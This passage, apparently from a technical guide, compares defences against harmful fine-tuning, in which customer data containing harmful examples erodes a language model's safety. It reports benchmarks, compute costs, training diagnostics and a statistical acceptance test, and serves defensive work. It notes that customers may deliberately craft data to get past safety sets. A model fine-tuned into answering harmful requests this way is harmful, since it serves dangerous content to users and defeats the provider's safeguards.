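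Neither mixing nor *Lisa* was consistently safer. Mixing was safer in three of the five settings, including Llama 3, where the gap was 19 points. *Lisa* was safer on arithmetic and with Qwen 2.5. Token averaging may explain the arithmetic result, but it doesn't explain why the order reversed between Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, since both learned the same task.

Task accuracy differed by less than a point on the two classification tasks. On GSM8K it was 60.0 per cent with no defence, 56.2 with mixing, 61.8 with *Lisa* and 66.2 with SafeGrad. SafeGrad may have scored highest because Gemma 3 could already do arithmetic, and keeping it near its starting point preserved this skill as well as its refusals.

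Yi and colleagues also tested PTST, which uses no safety examples. The provider leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when customers use the model. On SST-2 with Gemma 3, PTST had an average harmful score of 11.7, better than both mixing and *Lisa*, and needed no extra training. In a later test by Chen and colleagues, it reduced attack success on arithmetic jobs only from 87.9 to 74.6 per cent.

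### Half the customer's data harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 on safe BeaverTails answers. They then fine-tuned each model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful in the main test. They did not test plain mixing. The table gives their SST-2 results, averaged over three random seeds, with retention shares calculated from the harmful scores.

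| Scheme | Qwen 4B: harmful score | Qwen 4B: retention share | Qwen 4B: accuracy | Llama: harmful score | Llama: retention share | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | 35.0 | – | 94.0 | 78.6 | – | 83.0 |
| No defence | 54.6 | 0% | 97.3 | 91.0 | 0% | 99.5 |
| SaLoRA | 54.0 | 3% | 97.5 | 91.0 | 0% | 99.7 |
| *Lisa* | 48.9 | 29% | 96.8 | 88.7 | 19% | 99.8 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 52% | 96.7 | 83.1 | 64% | 100.0 |
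| AsFT | 37.1 | 89% | 95.2 | 80.0 | 89% | 98.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3 | 93% | 95.2 | 79.4 | 94% | 87.8 |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0 | 105% | 95.7 | 77.6 | 108% | 98.5 |

Across the nine combinations of model and task, the average retention share was 33 per cent for *Lisa*, 53 for SafeGrad, 97 for AsFT and 102 for the chance-constrained method. SafeGrad's share was fairly steady, between 48 and 65 per cent, while *Lisa*'s ranged from 12 to 49.

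Individual shares are uncertain because results vary between seeds. For Qwen 4B on SST-2, *Lisa*'s harmful score was 5.7 points below the undefended model's, with a standard error of about 3.8 points, so *Lisa* may have had almost no effect there. SafeGrad's reduction of 10.1 points is much more certain, with a standard error of about 2.6.

SaLoRA, which keeps the adapter away from safety directions chosen in advance, was no safer than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GuardSpace, also tried to reproduce SaLoRA and found it consistently worse than every baseline they reported. Because two groups other than SaLoRA's developers got poor results with it, providers have good reason to test it carefully before relying on it.

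The chance-constrained Llama model kept all of its starting safety but still gave unsafe answers to 77.6 per cent of harmful prompts. Meta's original model did so for 55.3 per cent, and none of the schemes brought Llama close to that rate. Entesari and Fazlyab's own safety training had made the original model less safe. The same training raised Qwen 9B's unsafe rate from 43.4 to 54.6 per cent, and only Qwen 4B became safer.

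### Safe models that learned little

SST-2 is a weak test of how much preserving safety reduces the customer's task accuracy, because Qwen 4B already scored 94 per cent before fine-tuning. The model had much more room to improve on arithmetic. The GSM8K results below are also for a harmful ratio of 50 per cent.

| Scheme | Qwen 4B: harmful score | Qwen 4B: retention share | Qwen 4B: accuracy | Llama: harmful score | Llama: retention share | Llama: accuracy |
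|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned starting model | 35.0 | – | 17.0 | 78.6 | – | 17.5 |
| No defence | 63.7 | 0% | 63.3 | 89.4 | 0% | 35.5 |
| SaLoRA | 65.6 | −7% | 65.5 | 89.5 | −1% | 33.3 |
| *Lisa* | 53.2 | 37% | 29.0 | 84.8 | 43% | 42.7 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 49% | 54.2 | 82.4 | 65% | 35.8 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 101% | 13.8 | 79.6 | 91% | 20.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8 | 97% | 13.5 | 77.8 | 107% | 17.3 |
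| Chance-constrained | 36.0 | 97% | 26.7 | 79.4 | 93% | 26.8 |

AsFT and Safe LoRA kept Qwen 4B safe, but both fine-tuned models were less accurate at arithmetic than the original. With Llama, Safe LoRA again failed to improve arithmetic accuracy, and AsFT raised it by only 3 points.

Undefended training raised Qwen's accuracy by 46 points. SafeGrad kept about 80 per cent of that gain and the chance-constrained method about 21 per cent, with accuracy varying widely between seeds. Neither scheme is better on both safety and accuracy. SafeGrad was both safer and far more accurate than *Lisa* with Qwen. With Llama, *Lisa* had the highest accuracy in the table, 7 points above undefended training, but was less safe than SafeGrad.

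Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is between schemes that hold harm at the starting level, where the chance-constrained method has the highest accuracy. Their argument holds if the provider treats the starting level as a strict limit. A provider that tolerates some added harm might choose differently, particularly when the file contains less harmful data. At a harmful ratio of 5 per cent, the chance-constrained Qwen model had a harmful score of 38.6 and an accuracy of 39.5. SafeGrad had a harmful score of 41.5 and an accuracy of 62.3, or about 23 more correct answers and 3 more unsafe ones per hundred.

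### Why the results disagree

The higher harmful ratio explains only part of SafeGrad's weaker result. Both studies include SST-2 runs at a ratio of 25 per cent, where SafeGrad's retention share was at least 92 per cent with Gemma 3 and about 61 per cent with Qwen 4B. *Lisa*'s share, by contrast, was about 42 per cent with Qwen 4B and probably lower with Gemma 3. It could have reached 42 per cent with Gemma 3 only if the starting model had scored above 30, which is unlikely because SafeGrad brought the same model down to 4.

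The tests differ in many ways. The table lists the main tests, including those in Chen and colleagues' paper on SPARD, which corrects the weights after a step breaks a safety limit.

| Method the paper introduces | Safety examples | Passes over the customer's data | Scorer | Aligned starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lisa* | 10,000 | 20, or 50 for arithmetic | BeaverTails moderation model | 33.9 |
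| SafeGrad | 100 | 10 | Llama Guard 3 | not reported |
| Chance-constrained | 5,000 | 20 | BeaverTails moderation model | 35.0–78.6 |
| SPARD | 3% of the file | 10 for arithmetic | GPT-4o-mini | 19.0–30.6 |

The starting model matters especially for SafeGrad, because its KL loss preserves the model's faults and so does not push a starting score of 35 down to 4. Some of the retention shares are also imprecise. Undefended SST-2 training added only 12.4 points to Llama 3.1's score, so a 2-point error changes a share by 16 percentage points.

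The choice of threshold can change scores without any change in the answers. Entesari and Fazlyab's classifier gives each answer a probability of harm, and they count the answer as unsafe if that probability exceeds 0.4. The aligned Qwen 4B model scored 35.0 at this threshold, but would have scored 25 at a threshold of about 0.5. A threshold of about 0.84 would also have eliminated SafeGrad's lead over Lisa on SST-2, because one answer in ten exceeded that probability under either scheme, which would have given both a score of 10.

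Safety rankings of fine-tuned models are especially sensitive to the choice of benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by safety under different combinations of test prompts and scorers. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for a specialist field, and one finance model moved across nine positions. Small safety differences between training schemes could easily depend on the choice of prompts and scorer too.

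The settings for *Lisa* probably put it at a disadvantage in both studies. Entesari and Fazlyab set its proximal penalty to 0.01, a hundredth of the default. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 0.01 was no better than none, so the comparison was close to a test of plain alternation. At a batch size of 10, the job also took only about 2,000 steps, enough for two cycles, each made up of 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps. Yi and colleagues' jobs took 1,000 steps. If they used the same blocks, the model went through one cycle, and its only safety block came before it had seen any customer data.

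Each of the four papers tests its authors' own method, which ranks at or near the top. This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers usually understand their own method best, tune it most carefully and choose tests that suit the problem they built it to solve. Tiansheng Huang, the lead author of *Lisa*, is also an author of *SafeGrad*, so *SafeGrad* is less likely to have tested *Lisa* carelessly.

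### Tests by other groups

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lisa was safer than SafeGrad. They trained two models on arithmetic, added harmful examples equal to 10 per cent of the task data, and averaged the results over four sources of harmful examples. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the rating was above 2.

| Scheme | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy (%) |
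|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 77.7 | 30.6 | 62.3 |
| No defence | 87.9 | 86.8 | 91.4 | 72.3 |
| Mixing | 73.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| *Lisa* | 19.1 | 78.5 | 24.2 | 65.0 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 64.3 |
| SPARD | 9.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 | 71.2 |

With Qwen, *Lisa* had a retention share of about 100 per cent, but the model gained less than a point of accuracy, compared with 9 points in undefended training. SafeGrad had a share of 84 per cent and kept most of the accuracy gain, a trade-off many providers would prefer. With Llama, SafeGrad did badly on both safety and accuracy, and its retention share was only 32 per cent.

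SafeGrad's result for Llama depended heavily on where the harmful examples came from. Attack success was 50.8 per cent with BeaverTails and 98.4 per cent with another collection whose requests Chen and colleagues had rephrased as questions. Without a defence, attack success on that second collection was 99.8 per cent, so SafeGrad gave almost no protection. Qwen scored 27.0 under the same attack, so the collection alone can't explain the failure. The near-constant scores in Yi and colleagues' tests evidently don't hold for every model and kind of harmful data.

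Mixing in about three randomly chosen safety examples for every ten harmful ones prevented only 15 to 21 per cent of the added harm here. On science questions, mixing was slightly less safe than using no defence (41.7 against 40.3).

The order of *Lisa* and SafeGrad reversed again, with SafeGrad safer, when Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of using LoRA. Attack success was 74.0 per cent with no defence, 69.0 with *Lisa* and 23.2 with SafeGrad, and accuracy was similar for all three. Under LoRA, *Lisa* had kept the model safer while it learned very little, and most of that safety disappeared once the model learned the task.

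Independent benchmarks cover few of these schemes. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) surveyed 24 recent defences and found that over 60 per cent used a combination of datasets that no other method had used. It also tested *Lisa* on the Llama 2 chat model with seven tasks. On clean data, *Lisa* was less safe than ordinary LoRA training, with attack success reaching 39 per cent, compared with at most 25 per cent for LoRA. When 30 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, *Lisa* was safer, with attack success of up to 49 per cent, compared with more than 62 per cent for LoRA. The test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. This may penalise a scheme that trains on BeaverTails, because many of the safe answers in that dataset are not refusals.

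*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested *Lisa* on three small models trained on SST-2 with 200 harmful examples among 2,000. *Lisa* lowered harmful scores by 9 to 12.5 points, from about 89 to about 78. But accuracy was close to 53 per cent with or without *Lisa*, and guessing would give 50. The models had barely learned to label reviews, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much safety *Lisa* retains when fine-tuning succeeds. Neither benchmark includes SafeGrad or the chance-constrained method.

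### What the schemes cost to run

The four papers measure the computing resources used differently. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 steps, Yi and colleagues multiplied GPU memory by time, Entesari and Fazlyab measured the time per step, and Chen and colleagues timed a complete job. The table gives each figure as a multiple of the figure for ordinary fine-tuning in the same test.

| Scheme | 1,000 steps | Memory × time | Time per step | Complete job |
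|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 1.06 | – | – | 1.03 |
| *Lisa* | 1.08 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| SafeGrad with cross-entropy | – | 1.97 | – | – |
| SafeGrad | – | 3.79 | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| AsFT | – | – | 3.73 | – |
| Chance-constrained | – | – | 2.01 | – |
| SPARD | – | – | – | 1.08 |

*Lisa*'s figure of 2.50 is an outlier. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, *Lisa* took 8.3 per cent more time and about 3 gigabytes more memory, which together raise memory × time by only about 15 per cent. Two other groups also found that *Lisa* adds little overhead, so the high figure probably comes from Yi and colleagues' implementation. However, the time per step doesn't account for the extra steps that safety training requires. When 100 of every 1,000 steps are safety steps, the provider needs 11 per cent more steps to give the customer the same amount of training.

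There is stronger evidence that SafeGrad needs much more computing resources than ordinary training. Entesari and Fazlyab found that it used 1.8 times as much memory and took 2.38 times as long. Multiplying the two gives about 4.3, close to Yi and colleagues' 3.79. Chen and colleagues' figure may be lower because of the task, since a batch of safety examples adds relatively less work when the customer's answers are long arithmetic solutions than when they are one-word labels.

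The KL loss accounts for much of this compute. With cross-entropy, SafeGrad used about half as much compute but was less safe. A provider could probably keep the KL loss and save some compute by calculating the reference probabilities once and reusing them for every customer, since the reference model and the safety examples never change. With LoRA, the provider can also recover the reference model by switching off the adapter, without storing a second copy.

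The chance-constrained method doubles the time per step, but its primal-dual variant takes only about as long as training with an ordinary penalty.

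## Running a job and deciding whether to accept the model

Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples and the provider has 100 safety examples. The provider trains a LoRA adapter for 10 passes over the customer's data in batches of 10, the sizes that Yi and colleagues used. With no defence, each pass takes 100 steps, so the job takes 1,000 steps and computes 1,000 batch gradients.

The time estimates below use step times that Entesari and Fazlyab measured on one A100 GPU, with a 4-billion-parameter model and SST-2 sentences. Training steps on longer customer answers would take more time.

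| Scheme | Steps | Batch gradients | Uses of each safety example | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Mixing | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Alternation, 100/900 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Projection with KL loss | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 5.6 |

Alternating blocks of 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps fits this job badly. To give the customer 1,000 steps, the provider has to run a second safety block for only the last 100 customer steps, which brings the total to 1,200. Blocks of 10 safety steps and 100 customer steps fit better. Each cycle is one pass over each dataset, and ten cycles take 1,100 steps, the same as mixing.

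Projection also needs 1,000 forward passes through the reference model, or only 10 if the provider stores the results for its 100 safety examples. Memory may be the tighter constraint, since SafeGrad needs nearly twice as much as ordinary training. The extra three minutes matter to a provider that runs thousands of jobs a day, but hardly at all for a single small job.

### Which scheme to try first

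If the provider trusts the file, it should start with mixing, which was as safe as SafeGrad when 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful and adds only a tenth to the training compute. The starting model should write the safety answers, with any unsafe ones corrected, and the program should average the safety and task losses separately.

If the provider doesn't trust the file and has enough compute to run a safety batch at every step, the KL loss at a fixed weight is a better start. The provider can add projection if the harmful score is still too high. A provider that is short of compute but can accept lower task accuracy could try *Lisa* with short blocks and a strong penalty, which needs little more compute than mixing.

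A provider that won't accept harm above a fixed level should set a limit on the safety loss instead of weighting it. It then has to be ready to tell some customers that their model learned less than they hoped.

### Ordinary settings as a control

A gentler training run with no safety data may keep much of the safety that a scheme appears to add. To measure how much, Kim, Kwak and colleagues trained all the weights of the Llama 2 7B chat model on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of general instructions with no deliberately harmful examples (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025). They took their default settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8, from Qi and colleagues (2023).

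They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes, and the number of batches whose gradients the program combines before each update. They gave more passes to runs with small learning rates or large batches because those runs learn more slowly. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase, and a usefulness score out of 10 from GPT-4o.

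| Training | Dolly: unsafe (%) | Dolly: usefulness | Alpaca: unsafe (%) | Alpaca: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0 | 4.46 | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.6 | 4.89 | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| Mixing in safety data | 4.8 | 4.30 | 9.8 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM projection | 0.6 | 3.81 | 2.3 | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7 | 4.33 | 3.1 | 5.38 |

Better settings alone made the model about as safe as mixing did. A provider that compared mixing only with the default run would attribute to the safety data an improvement that a lower learning rate could have produced without that data. Projection made the model safer than either method did, but less useful.

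LoRA is also a partial safeguard. The unsafe rate on Dolly was 3.7 per cent with LoRA instead of full training, so a provider that already uses adapters may have less to gain from tuning.

The weight-averaging result is hard to explain from the published rule. After each step, the rule sets

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

and the best results in the ablation came with η = 0.25. After ten steps, the starting model's share of the average would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one part in a million. The average would then be almost identical to the current weights and could hardly be much safer. The experiments probably used a different rule from the printed one, so a provider shouldn't copy the formula and expect the same result.

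Kim's team also tried a simpler method, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Giving the original model a larger share of the average made the result safer, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. With LoRA, an equal average means halving the adapter's contribution. The provider can test several multipliers without retraining.

The effect of stopping early is less predictable. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the unsafe rate on Dolly fell from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent as training continued, while at 0.00005 it stayed high throughout. When the file contains harmful examples, longer training can make the model less safe. In Yi and colleagues' runs at a harmful ratio of 25 per cent, the harmful score rose steadily under both mixing and *Lisa*. The provider should therefore save a checkpoint after each pass and test them all, because the earliest may not be the safest.

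These results provide little evidence about files with harmful examples, because a low learning rate slows all learning, good and bad. Kim and colleagues did test ten examples that teach a model to be absolutely obedient. The unsafe rate was 45.8 per cent with the default settings and zero with the best ones. But the usefulness score doesn't show whether the model trained with the best settings learned anything from the ten examples, so it may have been safe only because it hadn't.

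A reasonable control for the worked job would try three learning rates with each of two batch sizes. Those six runs would take about 14 minutes of training. The provider can compare its chosen scheme with the safest control run that reaches the same task accuracy. If the scheme is no safer than that run, it isn't worth using.

### What to log during training

The provider should keep about 20 of its 100 safety examples out of training and measure the safety loss on them after every pass. The loss on the other 80 can be misleading, because training with projection would use each of them 125 times and the model could memorise the answers.

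Recording drift also takes little compute. Measuring the cosine between the task and safety gradients takes more under mixing, because the program has to compute the two gradients separately. Doing so every 20 steps would add 110 batch gradients to the job, or 10 per cent.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out safety loss climbs steadily | The customer's data outweighs the safety data | Raise the safety weight or lower the learning rate; meanwhile, go back to an earlier checkpoint |
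| Safety loss falls in safety blocks and rises in customer blocks | Each block undoes part of the last one | Shorten both blocks in proportion, then add or strengthen the proximal term |
| Average cosine stays below zero | The file may contain harmful examples | Inspect the file; add projection or raise the safety weight |
| Harmful score is good but task accuracy is poor | The model has barely moved from its starting point | Loosen the penalty or limit, or take more customer steps |
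| Loss falls on the training refusals but rises on the held-out ones | The model has memorised the refusals | Add more varied safety examples or switch to the KL loss |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | The safety data contains too many refusals | Add harmless requests with helpful answers |

A saw-tooth pattern in the safety loss may persist even with more training. In Huang and colleagues' runs, plain alternation still moved the weights considerably within each block after 20,000 steps. The pattern is also easy to miss in a short job. With 100/900 blocks, the worked job has only two safety blocks, so the provider should measure the loss at the end of every block as well as after every pass.

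A single cosine reading means little. *NeuronGuard* (2026), another defence that edits conflicting gradients, reports negative inner products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. The average is more useful, especially when compared with the average from a known clean file for the same task. Yi's team measured a cosine of only −0.05 even at a harmful ratio of 25 per cent, so the provider can't rely on seeing a strongly negative value. With the KL loss, the provider should also ignore the first few readings, because the safety gradient starts at zero.

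When the provider suspects the file, SafeGrad's one-sided correction is a better choice than the random one in *NeuronGuard*. When two gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* picks one of them at random to correct, so that neither objective has priority. In the earlier example, with a task gradient of (6, −8) and a safety gradient of (1, 2), correcting the safety gradient gives (1.6, 1.2). Adding the task gradient gives (7.6, −6.8), and a step of size 0.01 then raises the safety loss by 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the plain sum.

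Poor task accuracy can be hard to recognise if the starting model was already good at the task, so the provider should measure that model's accuracy too.

### The acceptance test

The test prompts should differ from the safety data in their source, wording and kinds of harm. Otherwise a model could pass by learning the safety data, and the test would miss failures that the data does not cover. The provider should also report the results for each collection of prompts separately, because an average can hide large differences between them. With the best settings on Dolly, Kim and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 4.6 per cent of plain harmful requests but 48.9 per cent of jailbreak prompts.

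The provider should also run the same prompts on the starting model, to measure how much the job changed the model's answers, and on an undefended model trained with the same settings, to measure how much change the scheme prevented. The tests should include harmless prompts too, because a scheme can make the model worse at answering them. With A-GEM, the same Llama model scored 67.6 on harmless but complicated requests, compared with 80.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

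For a harmful score p, written as a fraction, and n test prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is about 3.5 points for a score of 35 per cent on 700 prompts, and about 1.2 points for a score of 4 per cent on 1,000 prompts. The formula does not work if the model gives no unsafe answers. The upper limit is then roughly 3/n, so a model that gives no unsafe answers on 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate of 0.3 per cent.

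Small differences in harmful score are easy to overinterpret. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected as especially damaging to safety. The harmful score rose from 33.9 to 34.6 without a defence and stayed at 33.9 with *Lisa*. They describe this as superior performance, but with 1,000 prompts each score has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance.

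The provider can get a smaller margin by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Suppose it decides before training to accept a score at most 2 points above the starting model's. The starting model gives 40 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the undefended model gives 190. The provider tries mixing first, and that model gives 70. Its retention share is 80 per cent, but it fails because its score is 3 points above the starting model's.

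In the log, the held-out safety loss rises and the average cosine is below zero. The provider removes the harmful examples it can find and trains again with the KL loss. It tests the new model on 1,000 fresh prompts, because repeated attempts on the same prompts would eventually pass by luck. The starting model again gives 40 unsafe answers, and the new model gives 46.

If the two models were tested on separate sets of prompts, the rise of 0.6 points would have a margin of about 1.8. The true rise could then be as high as 2.4 points, and the provider could not accept the model. But both models answered the same prompts. On 14 of them only the new model was unsafe, and on 8 only the starting model was. For b prompts of the first kind and c of the second, the margin on the difference is

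1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is about 0.9 points here. The upper end is 1.5 points, so the model passes the safety test.

The model still has to pass on the customer's task. With 200 held-out customer examples, an accuracy of 91 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the undefended model scored 92 per cent, the provider could rule out a large loss of accuracy from the safety training, but not a loss of a few points.

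The margin of error from the choice of prompts is enough to judge the one model that the customer will receive. To decide whether to make a scheme the default for future jobs, the provider has to know how much its results vary between runs with different random seeds. In Entesari and Fazlyab's arithmetic runs with Qwen 4B, the chance-constrained method's harmful score averaged 36.0 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The 95 per cent margin on that average is about 13 points, far more than the roughly 3.5 from the choice of prompts. Ten seeds with the same spread would reduce that margin to about 4 points.

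Harmful data that a customer has deliberately built to get past the safety set needs separate testing, with attacks designed for that purpose.
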